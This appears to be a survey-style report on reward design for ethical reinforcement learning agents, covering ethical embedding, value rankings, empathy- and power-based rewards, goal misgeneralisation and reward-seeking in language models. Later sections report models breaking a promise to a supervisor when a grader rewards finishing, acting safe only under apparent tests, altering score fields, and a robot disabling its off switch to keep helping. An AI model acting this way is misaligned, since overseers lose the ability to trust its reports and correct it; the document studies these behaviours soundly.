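People usually care about more than one value and put some before others. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) extends ethical embedding to a ranked list of values. Its example is a self-driving car whose behaviour depends on the order of three values: safety, comfort and achievement, where achievement stands for the car's own goal.

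An earlier version, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (2023), gives the details. The method ranks the values to settle conflicts between them, and achievement may not come first. A policy is ethical if it does best on the first value, does best on the second among the policies that tie on the first, and so on down the list. In a finite problem, some policy always meets this definition, so the method no longer needs the condition about norms and praise. Each value has its own weight, and a linear program finds weights for which the ethical policy beats every other policy on the convex hull.

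In the driving example, safety comes first, then comfort, then achievement. The car gets a reward of 14 for reaching its destination and −1 at other times, −10 for hitting a pedestrian, and −10 for driving over a bumpy patch. Pedestrians move partly at random. A policy that maximises only achievement has values of 10 for achievement, −20 for comfort and −7.5 for safety. The ethical policy avoids all the pedestrians and bumps, which raises comfort and safety to 0 but lowers achievement by 4, to 6.

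The program returned weights of 1 for achievement, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety, in the order in which the paper lists its rewards. With these weights, the penalty is 7.5 for hitting a bump and only 5.5 for hitting a pedestrian, although safety is supposed to come first. This can happen because the program minimises the ethical policy's total, which here is 6 whatever the comfort and safety weights are. The weights do no harm on a road where the best policy avoids both bumps and pedestrians. But if a designer reused this reward function on a road where the car had to hit one or the other, it would hit the pedestrian, so the weights have to be computed again for each new environment.

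That can take a long time. The researchers timed the algorithm on a 12-core computer, using artificial grids with one dimension for each value. With seven squares in each dimension, the average times were as follows.

| Values | States | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 2,401 | 6 seconds |
| 5 | 16,807 | 49 seconds |
| 6 | 117,649 | 12 minutes |
| 7 | 823,543 | 4.8 hours |

Of the 64 combinations of grid size and number of values tested, 13 took more than ten hours. The algorithm spends nearly all its time finding the convex hull. If people change only the order of their values, it can keep the hull and repeat only the last two steps, which take about a hundredth of a second. *Safety embedding* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) reports early work on a method that needs less computation and uses neural networks to put safety before the agent's task.

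### Where the ethical rewards come from

All of this assumes that someone has already written correct ethical rewards. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review, finds that researchers often add ethics to an agent as an extra reward, and urges them to now focus on how such rewards can represent ethics.

Ethical embedding makes mistakes in these rewards more serious, because it raises their weight until they override the agent's own goal. Suppose the agent in the Public Civility Game could take the garbage back out of the bin. Binning it over and over would then have the highest V_E, which by definition would make it the ethical policy. The algorithm would choose a weight large enough to make the agent do this instead of going to its goal.

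The designer at least doesn't have to get the absolute sizes of the rewards right. The 2023 paper on several agents proves that multiplying the normative or evaluative reward by any positive number leaves the same policies ethical, and the algorithm adjusts the weight to match. Halving the penalty for throwing garbage would change nothing important. The important choices are which acts to reward or penalise, and by how much relative to other acts of the same kind.

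*Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) adds a step before moral values are turned into rewards, defining them formally based on philosophical work. This makes the designer's assumptions easier to inspect, but can't show that they are right. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims instead to learn a society's values from people's preferences, which brings back the problem of distinguishing what people value from the mistakes they make.

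### Agents that fall short of the best policy

The guarantee covers only optimal policies, and trained agents are often not optimal. With a weight of 0.71, the civil policy earns a total reward of 2.294 and the norm-abiding policy earns 2.27. An agent that gets within about 1% of the best possible reward might therefore never use the bin.

A larger weight widens this gap. With a weight of 2, the totals are 5.39 and 2.27. But Mayoral Macau and colleagues warn that very large rewards make neural network training unstable and can lead agents to neglect their own goals, which is partly why they look for the smallest weight that works. A designer probably does better to set the weight a comfortable margin above the threshold than just past it, as in the 2021 example.

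Their agents behaved well even though neural networks are not guaranteed to find the best policy. A proof that covers imperfect learners would be more reassuring. *Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards* presents an algorithm for ranked objectives with a proven limit on its regret. However, this helps only if the agent uses that algorithm, and the environment was designed because the designer may not be able to choose how the agent learns.

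### Good on average

A weighted sum of rewards reflects only averages. If one agent breaks a norm once in each of ten games, and another breaks ten norms in one game and none in the rest, both lose the same amount of reward. The people harmed in the bad game do not benefit from the agent's good conduct in the other nine.

*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) studies ethical behaviour in Craftax, a survival game. In one test, killing a harmless creature such as a cow counted as a violation. An agent with no ethical reward scored 37.1 on average and killed at least one such creature in 95% of games. The paper then compares a fixed weight on the ethical reward with two alternatives. One adjusts the penalty during training to keep the average number of violations below a limit. The other treats each game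 separately and counts the agent's score only if the agent commits at most one violation.

| Method | Average score | Games with more than one violation | Average violations in the worst tenth of games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed weight | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |
| Limit on the average | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Limit on each game | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |

The comparison with the fixed weight probably exaggerates the benefit of judging each game separately. The fixed-weight agent had a low ethical weight, scored higher, and committed nearly twice as many violations overall, so it would have had more bad games in any case. Comparing the two kinds of limit is fairer, since those agents had similar scores and violation rates, and the difference between them is small. It was much larger in a second test, where the violation was cutting too much wood. The agent with a limit on the average committed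 more than one violation in 55% of games, compared with 10% for the agent with a limit on each game. But one training run in that test failed, and each method had only three runs.

This objection matters less for ethical embedding if the ethical policy never breaks a norm. The normative reward is never positive, so good games can't cancel out bad ones. If its average is exactly zero, the agent broke no norms in any game. This is true of the civil policy and the ethical car. In Craftax, strong fixed weights almost eliminated violations and lowered the score about as much as the other methods did. The objection is strongest when some violations are unavoidable, or when the designer tolerates a few in return for better performance.

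### Moral theories without a common scale

Designers may also be unsure which moral theory is right. Theories might disagree, for example, about whether a delivery robot that has promised to arrive on time should stop to help a stranger. One way to handle this moral uncertainty is to give each theory a probability and maximise the average of their scores, weighted by those probabilities.

| Theory | Probability | Stop to help | Arrive on time |
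| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only outcomes matter | 60% | 10 | 4 |
| Duties come first | 40% | −5 | 0 |

Stopping has an average score of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4, and arriving on time has 2.4, so the robot stops. If breaking the promise counted as −50 instead of −5, stopping would score −14 and the robot would drive on. Neither theory determines which number is right. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025) makes this criticism of combined rewards in general, arguing that moral theories usually have no common scale, so the result depends on how the designer happens to scale them.

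Rescaling each theory's scores to run from 0 to 1 doesn't fully solve this, because adding an option that nobody would choose can still change the decision. With the two options above, stopping gets 0.6 and arriving on time gets 0.4. Suppose a third option scores −50 on outcomes and −2 on duties, which is worse than arriving on time under both theories. Stopping still gets 0.6, but arriving on time now gets 0.94 and becomes the preferred option.

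The ranked lists of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues avoid the problem because a ranking needs no common scale. But the top-ranked value then overrides everything below it. If the robot put outcomes first because they were 60% likely to be what matters, duties would count only when two options had equally good outcomes. A ranking therefore suits people who are sure which of their values come first, which morally uncertain people usually are not.

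### Incentives and character

Ghasemi and Crowley also object from the standpoint of virtue ethics, which judges character rather than single acts or their results. A virtue is a lasting disposition, so an honest agent should stay honest when its incentives, partners or surroundings change. They propose testing agents by changing these conditions.

Ethical embedding would do badly on some of these tests. If the bin in the Public Civility Game were one step further away, the civil agent would reach both the bin and its goal one step later. Its total would be −0.59 + 1.68w, and the weight w would have to exceed 1.7. An agent that kept learning with the old weight of 0.71 would stop using the bin.

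For designers who can't change the agent itself, incentives may still be the best tool available. Those who can might use one of Ghasemi and Crowley's suggestions, which is to penalise an agent for departing from a template of virtuous behaviour:

average reward − λ × (average squared difference from the template's action probabilities)

The larger λ is, the more closely the agent follows the template, even when another action would earn more reward. Someone still has to write the template and choose λ, and the trade-off between virtue and reward is again a weighted sum. Ghasemi and Crowley favour keeping moral objectives separate for as long as possible, but leave open whether reinforcement learning can avoid eventually reducing them to a single number.

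## Rewards based on empathy or on human power

Ethical embedding needs someone to list the acts to reward and the acts to penalise. Other proposals try to do without such a list, for instance by giving an agent something like human sympathy or rewarding it for increasing what people can do.

### Why simple rewards might produce ruthless agents

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning typically has a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be, while the rest covers how to maximise it. The choice of reward function matters because an agent trained on a board game with the rewards for winning and losing swapped would become an expert at losing. Byrnes expects that the wrong reward function would make a powerful agent indifferent to whether people live or die, and he thinks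 nobody yet knows the right one.

A reward function responds only to what it can detect, so a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught. Suppose an agent gains 3 points of reward from a lie and loses 10 if it is caught. If the chance of getting caught is p, the expected reward from lying is 3 − 10p, which is positive whenever p is below 30%. Raising the penalty to 100 lowers this threshold to 3%, but the agent still gains on average from lies that are less likely than that to be caught.

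A companion post, *Reward Function Design* (2025), calls a reward function "behaviourist" if it depends only on visible behaviour and the state of the world. Byrnes expects an agent trained on such a reward to get away with small violations, learn that breaking rules unnoticed generally brings reward, and eventually look for chances to copy itself onto the internet and gather power. The argument mainly concerns future agents that learn as Byrnes thinks the brain does. It also assumes that overseers miss enough violations for the agent to learn this, which becomes more likely as agents get better at hiding what they do.

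Byrnes takes people as evidence that other kinds of reward function exist. On this view, the brain also runs a form of reinforcement learning, and its reward function consists of innate drives that make pain bad and eating when hungry good. Neuroscientists dispute this, partly because they define reinforcement learning differently. If it is right, a reward function can sometimes lead to compassion. Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being who offers a free bubble tea to anyone who presses a button that destroys a distant planet of happy aliens. Most people would refuse, even though nobody would ever find out.

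This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because people grow up in human bodies and cultures, among others about as powerful as they are, and some still become ruthless. Byrnes accepts that the same drives might produce different behaviour in a machine.

### How sympathy could extend to people out of sight

People refuse to press the button because the thought of the aliens' suffering is itself unpleasant. Byrnes uses the example of spiders to explain how a thought can trigger a reward. Genes can build a circuit that detects a spider in view, but not one that directly detects a spider behind the sofa. If only the sight of the spider were unpleasant, people would learn to close their eyes. Byrnes concludes that the system that produces rewards must itself learn and generalise.

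For sympathy, the proposed mechanism has four steps:

1. Innate circuits detect that a person is present from cues such as faces, voices and touch.
2. While someone is present, a separate predictor learns which patterns in the brain go with people and their feelings.
3. When nobody is present, the predictor stops learning but keeps running, so it responds to the mere thought of a friend in pain.
4. This response triggers a real negative reward, and the rest of the brain learns to avoid whatever led to it.

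The pause in learning matters most. If the predictor kept learning while the friend was away, it would stop responding to the thought of the friend's pain, because none of the innate cues would follow that thought. People would then learn to betray absent friends whenever it benefited them.

Byrnes considers how to build this into a machine in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. Engineers might let the agent watch videos of people, find its concepts of human emotions inside its network, and use face and speech detectors to tell when it is dealing with a person. An agent that applied sympathy too narrowly might care as little about people as people do about bacteria, while one that applied it too widely might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

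Deciding when to pause the learning is also hard. If the agent keeps learning from the detectors, new technology will eventually create situations where the detectors no longer detect what the designers intended. If it stops learning from them, its old reactions may stop making sense as the world and its understanding change. Byrnes has no solution to this.

### Pride as a check on sympathy

An agent motivated only by sympathy might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin, since it only wants people to feel good. Byrnes would therefore add a reward for approval, which the agent receives when someone it admires thinks well of it. People get a weaker version of this reward by imagining how others see them, and Byrnes thinks pride comes from this.

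Pride gives people a reason to act well now, whatever happens later. This matters because some safeguards concern how an agent behaves while pursuing its goal. If an agent only wanted people to end up in control, it could seize power today and hand it back in a century. An agent that wanted people to remain in control throughout would rate that plan poorly.

Rewards based on approval have their own dangers, since an agent that wanted admiration could brainwash people into giving it. Byrnes also imagines a pessimist who argues that people are honest largely because they fear getting caught, a fear that would not restrain an agent far more powerful than anyone else. An optimist replies that people also take pride in honesty for its own sake. Byrnes sides cautiously with the optimist but thinks such pride arises only under certain conditions.

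Rewarding an agent with people's approval may not create those conditions, because seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest. Byrnes would rather start with an agent that dislikes confusion and enjoys working things out. It might come to admire people who do the same, and then take pride in its own honesty and clarity. Byrnes calls this idea vague, and the right balance between sympathy and pride is unknown.

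### Giving an agent the concept of human flourishing

An earlier proposal, *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like AGI* (2023), bypasses the reward function and directly changes what the agent values. Byrnes compares this to someone whose hero tells them that the moon is wonderful. That person might then collect moon-themed cards, volunteer for a lunar mission, and oppose a villain who plans to blow up the moon. In Byrnes's simplified model, the value of a thought is a weighted average of the values of the concepts in it, so raising the value of "moon" affects every thought that involves the moon.

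The plan does the same with human flourishing:

1. Engineers train the agent until it understands human language well enough to have the concept.
2. They find the matching activity in its network, perhaps by recording what is active when someone in a video says "human flourishing". They then check that this activity stands for flourishing and not for a person saying the words.
3. They give the concept a very high value and let the agent's other values fade. The agent can then learn to value useful steps, such as charging its battery, because they serve flourishing.

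The engineers have to make this change after the agent understands the concept but before it can resist. Even then, Byrnes does not know whether the result would be good. The agent might stop people from altering themselves because what they became would no longer resemble *human* flourishing. It might come to value some of the steps toward flourishing for their own sake, or find that the concept is no longer coherent as it learns more.

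A commenter on the post objected that an agent can care only about what it can tell apart. Someone who wants to protect the moon but thinks it is a paper circle on the ceiling will protect the paper, and an agent that cannot distinguish real smiles from forced ones will pursue upturned lips. An agent will also judge any correction by its existing values, so it may reject one that makes its goal harder to reach. Byrnes agreed that the plan could fail in ways like this, but replied that people can care about things they will never see.

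The same commenter thought that desires should keep changing with experience, as when a child eats too many sweets and stops liking them. Byrnes had deliberately left this out. An agent acts on the values it has at the time, and if it wiped out humanity, its later regret would not help. The commenter answered that an agent intelligent enough to wipe out humanity would avoid destroying something it might later value. This answer seems weak because an agent that cares about future outcomes usually has a reason to stop its values from changing, and little reason to serve values it does not yet have.

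### Measuring human power

Flourishing is a rich concept that an agent could easily misunderstand. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose using how many different goals people could achieve as the target, which depends less on interpretation.

A goal in their model is a set of outcomes that someone might want. For each goal g, the robot estimates V(g), the probability that the person would achieve it if they tried, given their habits, their mistakes and what they expect others to do. With the settings used in the paper's experiment, the person's power in bits is

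W = log₂ X, where X = Σ_g V(g)²

Any exponent above 1 favours reliable options over unreliable ones. Suppose Ana lives in a four-floor building, and each floor is one possible goal.

| Ana's lift | Chance of reaching each floor when she wants it | X | Power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goes wherever she asks | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 2 bits |
| Serves only two floors | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 bit |
| Has two buttons, each for a random choice between two floors | ½, ½, ½, ½ | 1 | 0 bits |
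| Picks any floor at random | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | ¼ | −2 bits |

A robot that repairs the lift increases Ana's power whichever floor she wants. The sum covers every possible goal, so the robot needs no belief about her actual goal and avoids the difficulty of inferring it from her behaviour. It also gets no reward for persuading her to want a floor that is easier to reach, unlike the agent that used manipulative adverts in Armstrong and Mindermann's example. It still needs an accurate model of how she makes decisions, and somebody has to define the possible goals. If each room on the top floor counted as a separate goal, access to that floor would count for more.

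### Sharing power between people

To combine the power of several people, the robot calculates

U = −(Σ_h 1/X_h)^η

where h runs over the people and η is slightly above 1, which discourages large swings in power over time. The robot aims for a high discounted sum of U over the future. It favours better actions without always taking the best one, which limits the damage if the measure leaves out something important.

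Suppose Ana and Ben can each choose between two outcomes, so X is 2 for both and the sum in brackets is ½ + ½ = 1. If the robot takes away Ana's choice, her term rises to 1, and the sum is above 1 however much power Ben gains. The robot therefore never takes away Ana's choice to give Ben more power. Heitzig and Potham picked the formula partly for this property, which they compare to a minimal individual right.

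However, this protection fails when enough other people gain options. If Ana and three other people have two options each, the sum is 4 × ½ = 2. Leaving Ana with only one option and giving the others four each lowers the sum to 1 + 3 × ¼ = 1.75, which the robot prefers. Like other sums, this one cannot give Ana's choice strict priority over other people's gains.

The formula also allows a fair amount of inequality among people who already have many options. The robot will take one option from someone if this gives five more to a person who has twice as many options. When dividing money between two people, it splits the money equally if power rises in proportion to wealth, but may give it all to one person if each extra unit brings much more power than the last. The formula does not count the robot's own power. A robot that does research for people might therefore end up more powerful than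 they are, because only it can understand some of the findings.

### What a power-maximising robot would do

Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small simulated grid, where a locked door separated a person from their goal. The robot did not know the goal and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The test had only one person and one obvious obstacle, so it did not show how the robot would divide power between people.

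They also analysed other simple situations mathematically. In one, a patient person gives the wrong command 10% of the time, and the robot asks for confirmation twice before obeying. The robot also has a reason to label its buttons and keep to the labels, because it assumes people expect the worst action it has not publicly ruled out. Each binding promise therefore helps them plan.

The robot's treatment of its own off switch is more worrying. It would usually keep a pause button working but disable a button that would destroy it, because it could not help anyone once destroyed. If it thought, perhaps wrongly, that it was very helpful, it might disable the pause button too.

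### When more power is not better

More options can make a person worse off, and the measure allows for this up to a point. If the robot can offer any number of options, each serving a different goal, the number that maximises power is about

k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

where β measures how reliably the person picks what they want and ζ is the exponent, 2 in the formula for X. For β = 3, the robot offers 19 options. The person then picks the right one only 53% of the time, compared with 83% if there were five. The robot prefers the longer menu because it serves more goals that the person might have. Someone who only ever wanted one of the same five things would do better with the shorter one.

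People also sometimes want fewer options. Nina, the smoker who throws away her cigarettes every Sunday, might want an assistant to keep them out of the house. The robot would count this as a loss of power now, though better health might outweigh that loss later. It would generally give people the means to harm themselves only if it thought they were rational enough and unlikely to do so.

Deception can also increase human power. If people cooperated better while holding false beliefs about each other, the robot might encourage those beliefs. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the gap between what people expect others to do and what others do, but they are not sure that encouraging false beliefs is always undesirable, since the robot would do so only when it increased total power.

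In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes raises a more general problem for agents meant to empower people. People's goals can change, and even true information can change them, so it is hard to separate good advice from manipulation. The power measure neither rewards nor penalizes the robot for changing Ana's goals. If persuasion made her more decisive and also gave her new ambitions, only the decisiveness would affect the robot's reward.

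Byrnes adds that the better an agent can model a person, the more that person's choices look like effects of their biology and surroundings, so the idea that the person acts of their own free will loses its meaning. This matters less for the power measure, which depends only on what would happen if the person had each possible goal. Designers still have to tell the robot which parts of the world are people and which events are those people's actions.

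### Keeping a reward after the teacher leaves

People acquire many of their values from parents and others who praise or scold them, and keep those values when nobody is watching. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) presents a simple model of this, in which an agent moves around a grid of 25 squares with a few obstacles. The agent receives a penalty of 0.045 for each step forward, and a caregiver gives it a reward of 0.4 for reaching a green square. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver leaves. An ordinary agent then soon stops going to the square, because it is still penalized for moving and no longer gets a reward for arriving.

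The other agent has a second neural network that learns to predict the caregiver's reward from the state and action. After the caregiver leaves, the agent uses these predictions as its reward. It kept reaching the green square as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed. The second network learns only while the caregiver is present, much like the predictor in Byrnes's account of sympathy.

The learned reward also helped in harder environments. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained agents with one obstacle and then ran them for another 6,000 episodes with five obstacles and no caregiver. Agents that kept learning from their internal reward did significantly better than agents that stopped learning, and over ten runs they did not differ statistically significantly from agents that still received the caregiver's reward.

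In another test, the caregiver rewarded the agent when a second player reached the green square, which was possible only if the agent moved a boulder. The agent kept helping in new grids after the caregiver left. It had learned to value an outcome for someone else, but the outcome was easy to see and the caregiver rewarded it correctly every time.

The agent did worse when the network learned from a twelfth of the data. It moved in loops that earned more and more internal reward, and reached the green square less often. More data would not help if the caregiver's feedback was misleading. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner note that a person might naturally praise the agent as soon as it moved the boulder, which would teach it that moving boulders was the goal. The same confusion of means and ends trapped Marklund and colleagues' agent.

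### Agents that reason about what to value

An agent that internalises its teacher's values will also internalise the teacher's moral errors. Campolo, a researcher interested in machine ethics, proposes "free agents" that could find and correct such errors by reasoning. A free agent has three parts:

- a model of the world, which it learns from experience and reasoning;
- an evaluation of possible states of the world, which guides its actions and which the designer sets at first;
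- mental actions, such as recalling or comparing information, which it learns to combine into reasoning.

The agent can use reasoning to change what it values as well as to pursue it. Campolo illustrates this with a robot that follows fixed rules but also stores beliefs about what is valuable. A monitoring mechanism checks for conflicts between the robot's actions and these beliefs. When it finds one, it makes the robot act on the belief next time and rewrites the old rule. A free agent would form these beliefs through its own reasoning.

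Campolo hopes that such an agent would reach moral conclusions much as people do, by noticing that it could act differently and asking which goals are worth pursuing. Designers could encourage this by teaching it ethics. A free agent built 500 years ago might have told its makers that witch-hunts were wrong, whereas one that followed their values would have helped carry them out. Campolo also expects free agents to be harder to misuse than obedient ones, because many connected beliefs would support their moral behaviour.

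One reader objected that moral reasoning starts from instincts that evolution gave people, such as the desire for relationships and freedom from harm. If designers got these starting values slightly wrong, an agent could reason well and still reach conclusions that people would reject. Campolo replied that reasoning can overrule instinct. Many people are disgusted by snakes and insects but worry about the suffering of these animals, and Campolo thinks such people would still care to some extent if they lost their empathy.

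The example shows that reasoning can extend concern to new creatures, but the people in it already thought that suffering was bad. Consistency alone would not lead Campolo's own robot to care about suffering. Its programmers make it believe that yellow is the most important colour, so its mechanism for resolving conflicts makes it choose yellow shoes. Campolo accepts that some starting evaluations and environments could produce agents that want to do harm, and leaves finding the ones that don't to experiment.

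Those experiments would be hard to judge. The witch-hunters would probably have concluded that an agent that disagreed with them was faulty. Designers today would face the same problem if an agent rejected one of their moral beliefs, because they would have to decide whether the belief or the agent was wrong.

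## What trained networks learn from their rewards and environments

A designer who has found the right reward function still has to train an agent on it. Training reinforces whatever behaviour earns reward, and in a limited set of environments, agents with different goals can earn the same reward.

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent's skills carry over to new situations but the goal its designers intended does not. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earns a reward by collecting a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent learned to run to the right, and still did so when the researchers moved the coin. This was not reward hacking, because the reward function was correct throughout. But the training rewards were consistent with both goals, collecting the coin and running to the right. Inverse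 reinforcement learning faces the same ambiguity when it infers a goal from behaviour.

### Finding the levels that tell two goals apart

Langosco and colleagues found that the agent learned the intended goal if the coin was elsewhere in 2% of the training levels. Designers can include such levels on purpose only if they have already thought of the rival goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' method doesn't require designers to think of it, because an adversary picks the mazes with the most regret, which are those where the mouse's reward falls furthest short of the best possible.

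They call a level distinguishing if an agent can do as well as possible at the rival goal there and still do badly at the true one. For the mouse, these are mostly the mazes where the cheese is away from the top-left corner. Their first theorem shows how ordinary training can fail when such levels are rare. Suppose the return in each maze is between 0 and 1, 1% of the training mazes are distinguishing, and training stops once the mouse is within 0.01 of the best possible average. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 in each distinguishing maze, or 0.01 on average, so training may stop there. If 95% of the mazes it meets after deployment are distinguishing, and ignoring the cheese lowers its return by 0.8 in each, it falls 0.76 short of the best average. The theorem shows only that training could settle on such a mouse.

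The second theorem concerns training against an adversary that always finds the mix of mazes with the highest regret. In the simplest case, the mouse can see the whole maze, so a perfect mouse would have no regret anywhere. If training reduces regret on the adversary's mix to 0.01 or less, regret can't exceed 0.01 in any single maze, or on average in any mix of those mazes after deployment, whatever rival goals there might have been.

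An adversary that looked for low returns instead of high regret might choose mazes where the cheese is walled off. Even the best policy gets nothing in such a maze, so regret is zero and the mouse would learn nothing about its goal.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared this approach with standard training, which draws levels at random from a fixed distribution. They used three grid games and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

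| Game | Rival goal | Share of distinguishing levels that standard training needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese usually in the corner | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese usually on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Keys that open chests | Collect more keys than there are chests to open | About 10% |

One regret-based method stores the levels with the highest regret so far and trains the agent on them again. Another, called ACCEL, also makes small random changes to the stored levels. In the first game, every regret-based method led the agent to pursue the intended goal when 1% of the levels were distinguishing. When ACCEL was given the exact regret, it was robust in all three games, even with only 1 distinguishing level in 100,000.

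Calculating the exact regret requires the best possible return, which the researchers computed by solving each maze with a separate algorithm. A more practical method substitutes the best return the agent has achieved on that level. This worked poorly in the game with keys and chests, where ACCEL did worse than standard training. The distinguishing levels had only three chests, so the agent rarely got a high return by chance. Its best return was then far below what was possible, so the estimated regret was small.

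This weakness would matter more for language models than in a maze, because nobody can compute the best possible result for most of the work people want from them. The methods also depend on encountering or creating distinguishing levels. If there are none to start with, replaying old levels can't help, but ACCEL also changes levels, and it succeeded in some tests where those changes could move the cheese away from the corner.

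### When the rival goal is the reward itself

The adversary can move the cheese away from the corner, but it can't separate the cheese from the reward for reaching it, so an agent that pursued reward itself would go to the cheese in every maze and have no regret. A mouse in a small grid is unaware that it is earning rewards, but language models have learned a good deal about how developers train and test them. They could therefore learn to infer what the grader (any automated process that scores their output) rewards.

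*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. This is different from reward hacking. A model that has learned to skip difficult tests is hacking its reward even if it never considers the grader. A reward-seeking model may also behave well, as long as it believes good behaviour earns reward.

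Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run meant to improve its abilities, which included no safety training. One late version was asked for a random odd number and also given stray data indicating that a grader would reward even numbers. It reasoned that it should please the grader and answered 4.

Written reasoning like this is unreliable evidence, because a model can act on its beliefs about the grader without writing them down. The researchers therefore changed those beliefs and measured how behaviour changed:

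1. They generated documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, in which the grader rewards one way of writing code and another authority prefers the opposite way. For example, the grader might reward list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the Python language) while users prefer ordinary loops.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
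3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each used list comprehensions.

If the first copy used list comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap in the grader's favour would be 30 percentage points. The test includes users' preferences to rule out simpler explanations. A model that had read only that graders like list comprehensions might use more of them because it assumed that users liked them too, or just because the documents mentioned them. Putting the preferences in the prompt would have been easier, but models often suspect a test when they see such a conflict there. GPT-5.5 did, and it wrote the code that users preferred.

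Across 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow over the training run, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. In one honesty test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. The documents stated either that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse.

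| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The documents about a grader that rewards finishing barely changed how often the late version broke its promise. The documents about a grader that rewards honesty made it keep its promise nine times out of ten. An ordinary honesty test could therefore give a very misleading result if the model inferred that honesty was being scored.

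To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of another model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the method identified the right authority for each copy on a set of short programming tasks. The researchers also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack its rewards. Its gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second reward-hacking model changed much less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had taken up hacking less thoroughly.

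Training a model on overt reward hacking can apparently make it misbehave more on prompts unlike those in training. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic as evidence of this. A partial remedy, inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that the hack is allowed, so that what earns reward is closer to what the developers asked for. The model may still generalise in ways its developers don't want.

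Developers may not notice that a model has learned such shortcuts. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) describes four test environments with deliberate flaws. Models learned, for instance, to appear safe only when a situation looked like a test, or to alter a score field they could reach. Sometimes the normal performance score stayed the same or improved while the shortcut became more common. Some shortcuts also spread through further training or became harder to remove.

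It is unclear how general the o3 result is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), the blogger vigji tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on one model, and Olmo's training may have differed from o3's in length, variety or how easily a model could exploit its graders. The negative result still counts against assuming that reinforcement learning always makes models reward-seeking.

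The test also can't show why a model follows the grader. A model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or it might want approval to avoid being modified by its developers, so that it can pursue some other goal later. In a comment on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, someone who had examined o3's reasoning late in its training criticises the common view that o3 simply wanted reward on the task at hand. The commenter concludes that "we can't tell what it is".

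### Whether more varied training helps

The usual remedy for goal misgeneralisation is to train in more varied environments, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin. Højmark and colleagues warn that this may not remove reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward scores as well as one that does what its developers intended. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues present a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. They predict that more variety, with the same amount of computing power, favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking.

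When the number of training attempts is fixed, adding environments favours the general strategy of working out what a grader rewards over skills that work in only one environment. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 attempts, divided evenly among the environments. With 10 environments, the model gets 1,000 attempts to learn the skills specific to each one, but with 1,000 environments it gets only 10. In both cases, it can practise working out what a grader rewards in all 10,000 attempts.

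*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion using a toy model. Even if reward-seeking reasoning is very rare at first, enough variety can make it dominant by the end of training. The rarer it is initially, the more variety this takes, and the relationship is roughly a straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales.

How common a behaviour is at the start also affects how fast it spreads. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an equation from population genetics to predict this. Its training method has a language model attempt a task many times and reinforces the attempts that score better than the rest. If a behaviour appears in a share p of the attempts, and L = log(p/(1 − p)) is its log-odds, then

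dL/dt ≈ 2k × g × p(1 − p)

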